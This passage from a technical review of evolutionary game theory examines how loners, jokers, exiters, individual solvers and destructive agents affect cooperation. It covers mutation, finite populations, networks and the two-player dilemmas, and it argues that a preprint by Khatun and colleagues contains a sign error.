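Requejo and colleagues' conclusion that loner cycles disappear with mutation or noise holds for the replicator equation, but not for every learning rule. Hauert and colleagues simulated 5,000 individuals who each copied a randomly chosen individual whenever that individual earned more, however small the difference. They found stable oscillations with loners, and random changes of strategy had little effect on them. When individuals instead switched to whichever strategy was currently best, the population settled at the balance point. A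 lasting cycle is therefore evidence of harm only if we know the learning rule.

### Staying out for nothing

If h and a are both zero, the joker and the loner are the same player, one who stays out and gains nothing by it. Arenas and colleagues found that cooperators die out in this case, because the abstainers' share never grows. If abstainers start above 40.7% of the population in the five-player example, a few cooperators can spread at first, but their contributions make abstainers rarer. Once abstainers fall below 40.7%, cooperators decline for good.

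As a result, cooperation surges at most once. If the population starts with 80% abstainers and nearly all the rest are defectors, a few cooperators can grow to about a third of the participants before they die out. The population ends with about 3% abstainers and 97% defectors. Whatever the starting mix, abstainers end at or below 40.7% of the population, which explains why Arenas and colleagues always saw a majority of defectors. With a mutation rate of 0.001, they found a single stable state made up mostly of defectors.

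### Exiters and individual solutions

Other researchers have modelled opting out in two-player games, where it cannot shrink the group without ending the game. These models differ in what the other player receives when one opts out.

| Type of non-participant | Own payoff | A cooperator who meets one earns | A defector who meets one earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loner | a | a | a |
| Exiter | a | 0 | 0 |
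| Individual solver | B − q | B − 2 | 0 |

The first row describes the loner of the two-player literature, whose partner also receives the outside payoff, so e = a. *Exit rights open complex pathways to cooperation* (Shen, Jusup and colleagues, 2020) introduced the exiter, who leaves the partner with nothing, so e = 0. The game is a weak prisoner's dilemma, in which a cooperator who meets a defector earns 0 instead of a negative payoff. In a well-mixed population that plays the game once, the only stable state is that everyone exits, however small the exit payoff. A newcomer among exiters earns 0 while they earn a. Among loners, the newcomer would also earn a, and this tie would allow occasional bursts of cooperation.

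On a square lattice, where each individual plays with four neighbours and copies them, exiters do help cooperators. When the temptation payoff T is above about 1.04, defectors take over if the exit payoff is zero, but a small exit payoff lets all three types coexist, replacing one another in cycles. At T = 1.4, this coexistence lasts until the exit payoff reaches about 0.49. Cooperators take over between about 0.49 and 0.52, and exiters take over above that. As in the well-mixed public goods game, harmless abstainers need some outside payoff to keep defectors in check. Shen and colleagues infer that the payoff to a loner's partner is practically irrelevant to the cycles, but their evidence comes from networks. In a well-mixed population, that payoff determines whether a state in which nobody participates can resist newcomers.

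An individual solver deals with a shared problem for itself alone, for example by moving away from an area at risk from climate change. Takesue (2024) modelled this option in *Evolution of cooperation in a three-strategy game combining snowdrift and stag hunt*. Solving the problem is worth B to each player. A joint solution has a total cost of 2, which two cooperators split equally and a lone cooperator bears in full. An individual solution costs q, which is more than a cooperator's half share of 1 but less than the full 2. An individual solver affects its partner exactly as a defector would. The effect e is therefore no longer the same for every partner, since it is B − 2 for a cooperator and 0 for a defector.

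When B is greater than 2, cooperators and defectors by themselves play a snowdrift game and settle at a share (B − 2)/(B − 1) of cooperators. Individual solvers cannot invade this mixture if

(B − 1)(q − 1) > 1.

With B = 3.6 and q = 1.6, the left side is 1.56. The mixture has 62% cooperators and earns 2.2 on average, so individual solvers, who earn 2, cannot displace it. With B = 3 and q = 1.2, the left side is only 0.4, and individual solvers displace a mixture that was half cooperators. No cooperators remain, but the average payoff rises from 1.5 to 1.8, because individual solvers can displace the mixture only when they earn more than it does. A population of only individual solvers is stable in both cases, so in the first case it can stay at a payoff of 2 even though the mixture would earn 2.2.

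Takesue (2025), in *Hinderance of cooperation by individual solutions*, studied the harder case with B below 2, where cooperators and defectors play a prisoner's dilemma. In a well-mixed population, individual solvers always take over. On a square lattice with B = 1.9, cooperation survived because the strategies kept replacing one another in a cycle, but cooperators never exceeded 23% of the population. Takesue also tried a version in which the payoffs can be set separately, with R = 1, T = 1.6, S = −0.16 and an individual solution that yields 0.38. Without mutation, every simulation ended in full cooperation. When one update in 10,000 was random, defectors kept appearing inside the clusters of cooperators, and individual solvers took over. Shen and colleagues ran their lattice simulations without mutation, so the ranges in which cooperators won outright may also depend on its absence.

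The learning rule also matters. In *Myopic Best Response as a Double-Edged Mechanism in Networked Social Dilemmas*, Takesue (2026) let individuals on a square lattice choose the best reply to their four neighbours' current strategies. For B up to 3, cooperation generally survived only when B exceeded 7/3 and q exceeded 7/4. These are roughly the conditions under which someone with a single cooperating neighbour does best by cooperating too. Individuals who follow this rule therefore generally cooperate only when an individual solution costs nearly as much as solving the problem for both players.

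### What needs harm and what needs only absence

In the well-mixed public goods game, simply staying out shrinks the groups enough to make cooperation advantageous for a while. Cooperators return repeatedly only if non-participants also do better than defectors, either by doing harm or by receiving an outside payoff. Harm is necessary for the outward spiral and, under the replicator equation, for a cycle that survives mutation.

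Earlier models had found that voluntary participation can sustain altruistic punishment, in which people give up some of their own payoff to penalise defectors. Song and colleagues found that this depends on non-participants, or loners, having no effect on the public good. If loners harm or benefit it, they can break the cycle that keeps punishers in the population.

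## Does the cycle survive in finite populations, under other learning rules and on networks?

A rare type can vanish by chance in a finite population, and people may not copy each other the way the replicator equation assumes.

### Mutation and the size of the cycle

In the infinite population studied by Arenas and colleagues, the joker cycle shrinks as mutation becomes more frequent, and at a mutation rate of about 0.01 it gives way to a steady mixture. According to *Chimera states in a network-organized public goods game with destructive agents*, this change is a supercritical Hopf bifurcation, in which a stable cycle grows from zero size as the mutation rate falls below a critical value. A small disturbance to the mixture causes oscillations that die away above the critical rate and grow into the limit cycle below it. Just below the critical rate, the population therefore makes small oscillations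 around the mixture rather than full bursts of cooperation.

The critical rate depends on how much harm the jokers do. Solving the replicator-mutator equations for n = 5 and r = 3 gives these approximate values, which do not appear in the papers.

| Harm done by each joker (h) | Mutation rate above which the cycle disappears |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.001 |
| 0.25 | 0.005 |
| 0.40 | 0.009 |

At a mutation rate of 0.001, jokers who do much less harm than 0.1 produce a steady mixture, even though they would drive the population outwards without mutation.

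These critical rates are low compared with the strength of the outward spiral. In Mobilia's rock-paper-scissors game, mutation damps a disturbance at the rate 3μ. At that rate of damping, the cycle with h = 0.4 would survive up to a mutation rate of about 0.04. But Mobilia's three types are equally common at the balance point, whereas cooperators make up only 6% to 8% of the joker population at its balance point. Mutation adds cooperators at nearly the same rate however few there are, so it affects them much more when they are rare.

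Mutation also shifts the steady mixture towards defection. Because there are more defectors than cooperators, more defectors mutate into cooperators than cooperators into defectors. The shares stay constant only if defectors offset this loss by earning more than cooperators, which they do only in larger groups with fewer jokers. With h = 0.4, defectors are 51% of the mixture without mutation and about 64% at a mutation rate of 0.01.

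### A finite population and three ways of copying

Requejo and colleagues simulated populations of 100 and 1,000 individuals with the standard values n = 5, r = 3 and h = 0.4. Each simulation began with equal numbers of the three types. In every time step, each individual played enough rounds in randomly drawn groups for its payoff to equal the average for its type, so chance affected the results only through copying and mutation.

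A finite population slightly favours defectors because a cooperator cannot meet itself, and so has one fewer cooperator to meet than a defector does. In a population of 100 without jokers, this raises the advantage of defecting from 0.4 to 0.424.

After each round of play, one individual could change its strategy. Requejo and colleagues compared three rules for this step.

Unconditional imitation is the rule from Hauert and colleagues' loner simulations: an individual copies a randomly chosen other whenever the other earns more.

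Under proportional imitation, a player copies a higher earner with a probability equal to the difference between their payoffs divided by the largest difference possible in the game. In a very large population, this rule leads to the replicator equation.

The Moran process, which comes from population genetics, picks one individual to be the model, with a probability proportional to its fitness. A copy then replaces another individual chosen at random. Successful types are more likely to spread, but a less successful type can also do so by luck. Fitness depends on the payoff P and a selection strength s:

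F = 1 − s + sP.

Payoffs have no influence at s = 0 and more influence as s grows. Fitness must stay positive, and a lone defector among jokers earns −1.6, so s must be below 1/2.6, or about 0.385. Requejo and colleagues therefore used s = 0.38 for the Moran process in their main comparison, but kept payoffs at full strength (s = 1) for the two imitation rules.

Under every rule, an individual mutates with probability 2μ after each chance to copy, and is equally likely to become either of the other two types. With μ = 0.001, cooperators, defectors and jokers replaced one another in the familiar order under all three rules and at both population sizes.

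### When mutations are rare

If mutations are rare enough, a mutant either takes over or dies out before the next one appears. The population then consists of a single type nearly all the time, and it switches to another type only when a mutant takes over.

Under both imitation rules, nobody copies an individual who earns less. In the standard example, when only two types are present, defectors always earn more than cooperators, jokers more than defectors, and cooperators more than jokers. A mutant therefore always takes over if its type earns more than the residents, and always fails otherwise. Each population waits equally long, on average, for a successful invader, so each type prevails a third of the time. If h is greater than 0.5, cooperators can no longer invade jokers, and the population ends up with jokers permanently except for brief appearances by mutants.

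Requejo and colleagues describe limit cycles as a generic feature of the joker game, but in this regime only the order of the types is fixed. With μ = 0.00005, the mutant needed for the next step appears after 20,000 updates on average, but the wait varies so widely that the length of a full round has a standard deviation of about 58% of its mean. The cycle therefore lacks the regular period it has in an infinite population.

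The succession does not depend on harm either. A harmless loner with an outside payoff between 0 and r − 1 also displaces defectors and gives way to cooperators, if a lone cooperator can keep the return on its investment. Under either imitation rule, the strategies would follow one another in the same order and again take equal shares of time. Requejo and colleagues simulated harmless jokers, but not loners with an outside payoff. Their results show that joker cycles survive in finite populations, but not that loner cycles would fail there.

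Harmless jokers who earn nothing can set off a burst of cooperation by chance. With h = 0, jokers and defectors earn the same when there are no cooperators, so the number of jokers drifts at random. In one simulation of 100 individuals under unconditional imitation, jokers happened to replace the defectors, cooperators then took over, and defectors returned. Such events were very rare, and the population consisted of defectors most of the time.

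### How long a takeover lasts

When mutations are extremely rare, the two imitation rules give the same shares of time, but their takeovers differ greatly in length. The formulas for payoffs and copying give the average number of updates a single newcomer needs to replace the other 99 individuals if no further mutations occur. The values for proportional imitation assume a maximum possible payoff difference of 2.4.

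| Newcomer | Residents | Unconditional imitation | Proportional imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defector | Cooperators | 1,000 | 5,800 |
| Joker | Defectors | 1,000 | 98,000 |
| Cooperator | Jokers | 1,000 | 2,600 |

Under unconditional imitation, the size of an advantage does not matter, so the three takeovers are equally fast. Under proportional imitation, almost nobody copies a lone joker, because it earns only 0.004 more than the average defector. About 60% of the 98,000 updates pass before the joker gains its first imitator. Jokers start slowly in the infinite population for the same reason.

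This explains why Requejo and colleagues found that proportional imitation prolonged the periods of defection, and why their simple description of one takeover at a time stops being accurate at a lower mutation rate under this rule. At μ = 0.00001, the right mutant appears about every 100,000 updates, which is roughly as long as jokers need to replace defectors. New mutants therefore arrive before the takeover ends.

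### Weak selection and the Moran process

Under the Moran process, even a favoured mutant usually dies out by chance. For a population of 100 with s = 0.38, the standard formulas give a lone defector about an 11% chance of taking over a population of cooperators, a lone joker about a 4.5% chance against defectors, and a lone cooperator a 24% chance against jokers. Defector populations therefore last longest. When mutations are very rare, these chances imply that cooperators prevail about 26% of the time, defectors 62% and jokers 12%. The figure for cooperators agrees with the roughly 25% that Requejo and colleagues report for stronger selection.

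Weaker selection is better for cooperation. With s between 0.005 and 0.05, cooperators prevailed almost half the time, the best result under any of the three rules. Under weak selection, a mutant's success depends on payoffs throughout the takeover. On average over the takeover, defectors earn 0.42 more than cooperators, jokers earn 0.51 more than defectors and cooperators earn 1.49 more than jokers, so cooperators are the hardest to displace. Under strong selection, the first few steps matter most, when jokers have almost no advantage over defectors.

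The benefit disappears if selection is even weaker. At s = 0, payoffs have no influence, and each type prevails a third of the time. These results come from populations of 100, and the range of s that favours cooperators would probably differ in a larger population, where chance matters less.

### When mutations become frequent

Requejo and colleagues distinguish three ranges of mutation rates, whose limits depend on the copying rule. They counted a population as consisting of a single type when that type made up more than 95% of it.

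| Mutation rate | Behaviour of a population of 100 |
|---|---|
| Below about 0.00001 to 0.0001 | A single type nearly all the time, with occasional takeovers |
| From there up to about 0.001 to 0.01 | Clear cycles, with about half the time spent in mixed populations |
| Higher | Mostly defectors, with populations of a single type very rare |

In the middle range, a type can peak without taking over completely. In one simulation with 100 individuals and μ = 0.001, cooperators never exceeded 80% of the population during their bursts.

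The loss of the cycle at high mutation rates resembles the Hopf bifurcation, although random fluctuations never fully stop in a finite population. Requejo and colleagues calculated how often each possible composition occurs. The most likely compositions lie near the edges and corners of the triangle when mutations are rare, but cluster around a single point when mutations are frequent. This point is a mixture with many defectors under proportional imitation and the Moran process, and a population of defectors under unconditional imitation.

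### Many populations connected in a ring

Kouvaris, Requejo and colleagues, in *Chimera states in a network-organized public goods game with destructive agents*, connected 1,000 populations in a ring. Each one is large and well mixed and runs through the joker cycle by itself. It is also influenced by the R nearest populations on either side. For cooperators in population i, the equation is

dxᵢ/dt = (selection and mutation within population i) + σ(x̄ᵢ − xᵢ),

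where x̄ᵢ is the average share of cooperators in the 2R neighbouring populations and σ is the strength of the coupling. The shares of the other types change in the same way. In the simulations σ was 0.008, so a population with 10% cooperators whose neighbours average 60% gains 0.004 per unit of time from the coupling. By comparison, mutation at the rate of 0.001 used in these simulations pulls each share towards one third with a strength of 0.003.

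If all the populations are in step, cooperation surges everywhere at once, and the coupling has no effect because neighbours have the same composition. Stronger coupling generally leads to this synchrony.

The ring can also settle into a chimera state, in which some regions are synchronised and others are not, even though every population follows the same rules and has the same number of neighbours. Kouvaris and colleagues identified these states partly by counting how many cycles each population completed in a given time. Populations in a synchronised region all cycle at the same speed, while those in an unsynchronised region cycle faster and at speeds that vary from place to place.

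With h = 0.23, the number of regions depended on how far the coupling reached.

| Neighbours on each side (R) | Share of the ring that influences each population | Synchronised regions, with as many unsynchronised ones between them |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | 14% | 8 |
| 110 | 22% | 6 |
| 150 | 30% | 4 |
| 320 | 64% | 2 |

Neighbouring synchronised regions are half a cycle apart, so their number is always even. Together they cover more of the ring when the coupling reaches further.

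Whether the populations synchronise also depends on the ring's history. Kouvaris and colleagues started from a chimera state with four synchronised regions at a coupling range of R = 180 and slowly increased the harm, h. At a certain value of h, the whole ring suddenly synchronised. When they reduced the harm again, the chimera state returned, but only at a lower value. Between the two values, the ring can be in either state, depending on which state it started in. Changing R with the harm fixed at 0.23 produced a similar effect.

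The joker cycle thus survives this kind of coupling, but the effect on cooperation is less clear because Kouvaris and colleagues measured when the bursts happen and how regular they are, not the average share of cooperators. They conjecture that the faster cycling in chimera states could speed up evolution or innovation. They also point out that chimera states in finite systems are known to be transient, so a pattern that looks steady in a simulation may eventually break up.

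The coupling term treats all three types alike. Kouvaris and colleagues compare it to cooperators and defectors moving between populations, but jokers must spread at the same rate because the three shares add up to 1. Types that move at different speeds need a different equation, which Requejo and Díaz-Guilera (2016) derived in *Replicator dynamics with diffusion on multiplex networks*. Their equation has an additional term that accounts for changes in the size of each local population. They showed that holding these sizes constant gives the faster-moving types an advantage that has nothing to do with their payoffs. The additional term is zero when speeds and population sizes are equal, so this problem does not arise in the ring model, but it would if jokers moved between populations and cooperators stayed put.

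### Individuals on a lattice or in overlapping groups

Each point on the ring is a whole population in which everyone can meet everyone else. In a network of single individuals, each plays only with a few fixed neighbours. There appears to be no published study of jokers on such a network.

Two recent studies of public goods games on networks of groups include only cooperators and defectors, so they don't show what effect a third type that damages the groups would have. *Evolutionary game dynamics for higher-order interactions* (2025) represents groups as links that can join more than two individuals, and compares the chances that cooperators take over under different copying rules. *Emergence of cooperation promoted by higher-order strategy updates* (2025) uses a similar network but lets individuals consider whole groups when deciding whether to switch strategy. In that model, overlaps between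 groups could promote cooperation, and the group-based rules favoured cooperators more than copying between pairs did in most of the networks studied.

A short calculation suggests that the long period of defection before jokers become common could be much shorter on a lattice. Suppose each individual on a square lattice belongs to five groups of five, one centred on itself and one on each of its four neighbours. A lone joker among defectors shares two groups with each adjacent defector. With h = 0.4, that defector loses 0.1 in each group, or 0.2 in total. In a well-mixed population of 100, the average defector would lose only 0.02 over five games, and less in a larger population. On the lattice, the joker damages only twelve defectors, however large the population is, and 40% of the damage falls on the four adjacent ones. If individuals copy only adjacent neighbours, only these four could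 copy the joker.

On a lattice, the condition for cooperators to return would at first stay the same. A lone cooperator surrounded by jokers has four jokers in each of its five groups, so it still needs r > 1 + (n − 1)h to earn more than they do. Only simulations could show whether the three types would then keep replacing one another across the lattice, settle into a patchwork or be reduced to a single type.

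The newer models with constructive agents have not been extended to networks either. Khatun and colleagues study the two-player dilemmas only in infinite, well-mixed populations. Dong and colleagues, who study a public goods game, leave networks to future research. Frequent mutation also ends the cycle in their game.

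## What do destructive agents do in the four two-player dilemmas?

In two-player dilemmas, destructive agents can displace defectors, but cooperators do not then displace the destructive agents. Khatun and colleagues studied this without mutation. They used the general payoff table for non-participants, with the effect on others set to −h.

| | Against a cooperator | Against a defector | Against a destructive agent |
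|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperator | 1 | −Dr | −h |
| Defector | 1 + Dg | 0 | −h |
| Destructive agent | a | a | a |

Because a is below 1, destructive agents (destroyers) always earn less than two cooperators earn from each other. No cycle of cooperation appears in the two-player dilemmas because a cooperator who meets a destroyer has nobody to cooperate with and loses h, whereas a lone cooperator in the joker game can still invest and keep the return.

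The examples below use a = 0.2 and h = 0.3 unless otherwise stated, and set Dg and Dr to 0.5 or −0.5 depending on the game.

### Which populations destroyers can enter

A population of destroyers is stable in all four games. A cooperator or defector who enters it earns −h while the destroyers earn a, so newcomers decline at the rate a + h. Destroyers do no damage once they are the whole population, because nobody is left to harm. The average payoff is then a, up from 0 if they replaced defectors and down from 1 if they replaced cooperators.

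Rare destroyers do almost no damage because few players meet them. Whether they can spread while rare therefore depends on their own payoff, not on the harm they do.

| Residents | Residents' average payoff | Rare destroyers spread if |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperators | 1 | never, since a is below 1 |
| Defectors | 0 | a is above 0 |
| The stable mixture in chicken | −Dr(1 + Dg)/(Dg − Dr) | a is above this payoff |

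When a = 0, rare destroyers and defectors tie, and that case needs separate treatment.

Destroyers also take the same amount from cooperators and defectors, so they never change which of the two earns more. If f is again the cooperators' share of the participants and z the share of destroyers, the advantage of defecting is

P_D − P_C = (1 − z)[Dg·f + Dr·(1 − f)].

A larger share of destroyers shrinks this difference, because fewer meetings are between participants, but it cannot reverse the sign.

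### Prisoner's dilemma

Defectors always earn more than cooperators in the prisoner's dilemma, so the cooperators' share of the participants, f, keeps falling. With Dg = Dr = 0.5, participants earn an average of f from one another. Rare destroyers earn 0.2, so they begin to spread once f falls below about 20%. Defectors earn less than destroyers in any mix of the two, so destroyers then take over completely. This happens in every population that starts with at least a few defectors and a few destroyers.

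The takeover can begin with a steep decline in the destroyers' share of the population. If the population starts with 90% cooperators, 5% defectors and 5% destroyers, the participants at first earn far more than 0.2, and the destroyers' share falls to about 0.13% before it recovers. The share always recovers in an infinite population, but a population of a few hundred would probably lose its last destroyers at this stage. Defection would then continue until a new destroyer appeared.

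Destroyers do not need to do harm to displace defectors here, since harmless exiters with the same payoff would displace them too.

### Harmony

With destroyers in the population, universal cooperation remains stable in harmony, but universal destruction becomes stable as well.

The contest between cooperators and destroyers alone is simple to work out. If a share x of the population cooperates, a cooperator earns x − h(1 − x) on average and a destroyer earns a. Cooperators therefore win if

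x > (a + h)/(1 + h).

With a = 0.2 and h = 0.3, this threshold is 0.385, compared with 0.2 if the destroyers did no harm. The destroyers' own payoff, a, affects the threshold more than the harm they do, h. Increasing a by 0.1 raises the threshold to 0.46, while increasing h by 0.1 raises it to 0.43. Even if h were close to 1, 60% cooperators would be enough.

Defectors make recovery harder because participants earn less from one another when some of them defect. If half of the participants initially defect, cooperation wins only when participants make up more than about 51% of the population. The defectors eventually die out, but destroyers can become too common in the meantime.

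The prisoner's dilemma has the same threshold, but only when there are no defectors. If cooperators beat destroyers, a single defector can invade the cooperators, and destroyers can then invade the defectors.

### Stag hunt and chicken

In the stag hunt and in chicken, cooperators and defectors still earn the same when cooperators make up a share f* = Dr/(Dr − Dg) of the participants. At that share, participants earn M = (1 + Dg)f* from one another on average. If a is below M, all three types earn the same when the participants' share of the population is

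1 − z* = (a + h)/(M + h).

This is the same as the cooperators' threshold against destroyers, except that M replaces 1, because cooperators earn 1 from one another and this mixture earns M.

| | Stag hunt | Chicken |
|---|---|---|
| Dg and Dr | −0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and −0.5 |
| M | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Cooperators at the balance point | 45.5% | 23.8% |
| Defectors at the balance point | 45.5% | 23.8% |
| Destroyers at the balance point | 9.1% | 52.4% |
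| Effect on nearby populations | drives them away in every direction | attracts them along one direction and drives them away along another |

Neither point is stable, but both help to determine where other populations end up.

In chicken, destroyers either die out, leaving the usual mixture of half cooperators and half defectors, or take over, depending on the starting mixture. The balance point lies on the boundary between these two basins. The boundary runs from the corner where everyone defects to a mixture of 38.5% cooperators and 61.5% destroyers, on the edge without defectors.

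The mixture in chicken is stable only if a is below M, which equals −Dr(1 + Dg)/(Dg − Dr). This condition does not depend on the harm h. In the example M is 0.75, so the mixture is stable at a destroyer payoff of 0.2. If cooperating with a defector gains less, with Dr = −0.1 instead of −0.5, M falls to 0.25. Once a exceeds M, the balance point disappears and destroyers take over from every starting mixture of the three types. M is always below 1 in chicken, so some permitted value of a is high enough to remove the mixture.

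In the stag hunt, a population can lose cooperation in two ways, whose boundaries meet at the balance point. If cooperators make up less than half of the participants, defectors displace them and destroyers then displace the defectors. If cooperators are the majority of participants but destroyers are too common, the destroyers take over directly. For example, when 80% of participants are cooperators, cooperation wins only if participants make up more than about 48% of the population. When 60% are cooperators, participants must make up more than about 64% of the population.

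So destruction replaces defection as the alternative to cooperation in the stag hunt. If a is above M, the balance point disappears here too, but universal cooperation stays stable because a cooperator among cooperators earns 1.

Khatun and colleagues describe the balance points in their diagrams as an unstable node and a saddle, but their appendix for destructive agents lists only the three corners and the mixture of cooperators and defectors as rest points. Their formula for constructive agents gives the missing balance point if −h replaces the benefit. Their list also omits the threshold between cooperators and destroyers.

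### How much difference the harm makes

The payoffs lead to a simple rule for comparing harmful and harmless non-participants, which the preprint does not contain. Let p be the number of participants per destroyer, (1 − z)/z, and let A be the average payoff that participants earn from one another, which depends on f but not on z. The replicator equation then becomes

df/dt = −(1 − z)f(1 − f)[Dg·f + Dr·(1 − f)],

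dp/dt = (1 − z)[(A − a)p − (a + h)].

The factor 1 − z appears in both equations. It affects how fast the population moves but not the path it takes. The harm appears only in the last term, a + h, and measuring p in units of a + h removes it from the path altogether. As long as a is positive, a destroyer therefore has the same effect on the population's path as

(a + h)/a

harmless exiters with the same payoff. In the example, this number is 2.5. A population with 10% destroyers has 9 participants per destroyer, so it ends in the same place as one with 3.6 participants per exiter, or about 22% exiters, and the same ratio of cooperators to defectors.

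Harm therefore creates no new kind of outcome when a is positive. It gives each non-participant more weight, which enlarges destruction's basin of attraction wherever cooperation or a mixture is also stable.

The next table shows the size of this effect for a = 0.2. It gives the percentage of starting mixtures that lead to the cooperative state, if every mixture of the three types is equally likely. The values come from numerical integration of the two equations.

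| Game | Cooperative state | No third type | Harmless exiters (h = 0) | Destroyers (h = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | none | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Chicken | half cooperators, half defectors | 100% | 88% | 72% |
| Stag hunt | all cooperators | 50% | 44% | 35% |
| Harmony | all cooperators | 100% | 86% | 68% |

These percentages would change if some starting mixtures were more likely than others. If destroyers can only arrive a few at a time, they never displace an established population of cooperators in harmony or the stag hunt. They also fail against the mixture in chicken as long as a is below M. The smaller basins matter when destroyers can become common another way, such as by arriving in a large group.

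### When destroyers earn nothing

The original joker earns nothing, so a = 0 is the closest two-player counterpart of the joker game. Khatun and colleagues report that defection remains stable in this case. They find two stable states in the prisoner's dilemma, universal defection and universal destruction, and three in the stag hunt, where universal cooperation is also stable.

The payoffs contradict this. In a population of only defectors and destroyers, a defector earns −hz and a destroyer earns 0. The average payoff is −hz(1 − z), so the destroyers' share grows at the rate

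dz/dt = hz²(1 − z).

This is positive for every mixture of the two types. However few destroyers there are at first, their share increases until no defectors remain. In this case, a harmless abstainer (a = 0) would have no such advantage.

Adding cooperators does not protect defectors from destroyers. Cooperators raise the participants' payoffs and can reduce the share of destroyers for a while, but in the prisoner's dilemma they die out too quickly for the reduction to last. If 10% of the participants cooperate at the start and destroyers are rare, the number of destroyers per participant falls by about a fifth before rising.

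Arenas and colleagues had already reached the same result for jokers, who invade defectors whenever h is positive. Defection also fails the tie-break in Maynard Smith's test of evolutionary stability, because a defector earns −h against a destroyer while a destroyer earns 0 against another destroyer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Stability Concepts in Evolutionary Games* gives the full test.

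Defection can still look stable, because destroyers spread very slowly at first. The preprint's diagrams use h = 0.4, with a = 0 in one set and a = 0.1 in another. The table shows how long destroyers take to grow from a small share of a defector population to half of it.

| Destroyers at the start | Time needed if a = 0 | Time needed if a = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 256 | 32 |
| 0.1% | 2,512 | 55 |

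When a is positive, rare destroyers grow exponentially at a rate close to a. When a = 0, their growth rate is proportional to their own share, so if they start with a tenth as many, they take about ten times as long to become common.

Mutation removes most of this delay. In a rough calculation for the prisoner's dilemma with h = 0.4 and a mutation rate of 0.001, destroyers make up half the population after about 90 time units, even if everyone defects at the start.

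The destroyers' takeover benefits nobody when a = 0. The average payoff starts at 0, falls to −0.1 when destroyers make up half the population, and returns to 0 when no defectors remain.

### The sign error in the preprint

Near a population of defectors, the usual way to test stability is to ask whether small deviations grow or shrink in proportion to their size. With a = 0, a small share of destroyers does neither, so the test is inconclusive and the next term, which involves the square of the share, decides the matter. Khatun and colleagues calculated that term and obtained

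dv/dt = −hv²,

where v is a new variable that they introduced for the calculation. They concluded from the minus sign that v returns to zero and that defection is stable.

That is true only if v is positive. If v is −0.1, the right side is still negative, so v falls further below zero. In the preprint's coordinates v equals −z, where z is the share of destroyers and cannot be negative, so v is never positive. Substituting v = −z gives dz/dt = hz², the same slow growth of destroyers that follows directly from the payoffs.

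The same method gives the right answer elsewhere in the preprint, when it is used to test whether cooperation is stable at Dg = 0. The calculation again reduces to a squared term, Dr·v², but in this case v is the share of defectors, which can only be positive. Cooperation is therefore stable if Dr is negative, as the preprint reports.

Software may have made the mistake harder to notice. The preprint's diagrams come from a modified version of EGTtools, a Python package for evolutionary game theory. The package includes a stability check based on the linear approximation, which cannot resolve a tie of this kind on its own. It is unclear whether the researchers used it.

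With the sign corrected, the results for a = 0 are as follows.

| Game | Stable states in the preprint | Stable states after the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | defection, destruction | destruction |
| Stag hunt | cooperation, defection, destruction | cooperation, destruction |
| Chicken | mixture of cooperators and defectors, destruction | unchanged |
| Harmony | cooperation, destruction | unchanged |

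Chicken and harmony are unaffected because cooperators can invade a population of defectors in both games, so defection is unstable whatever the destroyers do.

The corrected results for a = 0 match those for small positive values of a, so giving destroyers a small payoff changes how fast defection disappears but not whether it does. In the stag hunt with h = 0.3 and a = 0, about 44% of starting mixtures lead to cooperation and the rest lead to destruction. According to the preprint, some of the rest would lead to defection instead.

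It is unclear whether the published article (Khatun et al., *Physical Review E* 110, 034307, 2024) corrects the error. Its catalogue entry has the same abstract as the preprint. According to that abstract, destructive agents "destabilize and may even replace defection" in the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt. That wording fits both the original result and the corrected one. The preprint's online record lists only the February 2024 version.

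### When destruction costs something

The stable states that the preprint reports for a = 0 do occur when destroyers lose a little by opting out. If a is negative but above −h, rare destroyers earn less than defectors and die out. Once destroyers are common, however, the damage they do costs defectors more than opting out costs the destroyers. In a population of only these two types, destroyers take over if their share is above

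−a/h.

With a = −0.1 and h = 0.4, destroyers need to make up more than 25% of the population to spread. Defection and destruction are then both stable in the prisoner's dilemma, and the stag hunt has three stable states, including cooperation. If a is below −h, destroyers lose more by opting out than they take from anyone else, and even a population of only destroyers is unstable.

Khatun and colleagues analyzed only zero or positive values of a. They suggested that researchers could in future study agents who harm both themselves and others, a motive they called sadomasochism.

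The sign of a non-participant's own payoff also mattered most for altruistic punishment in the group game that Song and colleagues studied. They calculated the long-run share of punishers for 10,000 random combinations of the model's parameters. When non-participants had a negative payoff, punishers were almost absent in the vast majority of cases, whether the non-participants helped the group, harmed it or had no effect on it. When the payoff was positive, their effect on the group mattered much more, and punishers could become common or disappear.

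## Why do destructive agents help cooperation in one model and not in the other?

In the public goods game, jokers displace defectors and are then displaced by cooperators, whereas in the two-player dilemmas, destroyers displace defectors and stay. Khatun and colleagues present this as a contrast between multiplayer and pairwise games. They also describe the prisoner's dilemma as a special public goods game with two players, so the contrast could be tested simply by playing the joker game in groups of two.

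### The joker game with two players

Arenas and colleagues treat this case in an appendix and prove that the balance point is unstable whenever 1 + h < r < 2. Two participants who meet share the public good as usual, but a participant who meets a joker has the public good to itself and bears all the damage. If r = 1.5 and h = 0.3, a cooperator who meets a joker invests 1, gets back 1.5 and loses 0.3, for a net gain of 0.2.

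| | Against a cooperator | Against a defector | Against a joker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperator | 0.5 | −0.25 | 0.2 |
| Defector | 0.75 | 0 | −0.3 |
| Joker | 0 | 0 | 0 |

As in larger groups, defectors invade cooperators, jokers invade defectors, and cooperators invade jokers. A defector among cooperators earns 0.75, while the cooperators earn 0.5. Defectors lose 0.3 whenever they meet a joker. A cooperator among jokers earns 0.2, while the jokers earn nothing.

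All three types earn the same when the shares of jokers and cooperators are

z = (2 − r)/r and x = 2h(2 − r)/r².

Each type has an average payoff of zero when the population is 13.3% cooperators, 53.3% defectors and 33.3% jokers. A small disturbance from this mix grows more than sixfold with each turn around it, which takes about 57 time units, and the population spirals out towards the edges of the triangle of possible mixes. With mutation at a rate below about 0.006, the population settles into a limit cycle. Jokers can therefore set off recurring bursts of cooperation even when people only meet in pairs, so the number of players in each game cannot explain the difference between the two models.

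### Changing one entry

In Khatun and colleagues' payoff table, a cooperator and a defector each lose h when they meet a destroyer. Changing only the cooperator's payoff against a joker, from 0.2 to −0.3, gives the same structure here. Doubling all the payoffs then gives exactly their prisoner's dilemma with Dg = Dr = 0.5, a = 0 and h = 0.6.

| | Cooperator earns 0.2 against a joker | Cooperator earns −0.3 against a joker |
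|---|---|---|
| Average advantage of defecting | 0.25(1 − z) − 0.5z | 0.25(1 − z) |
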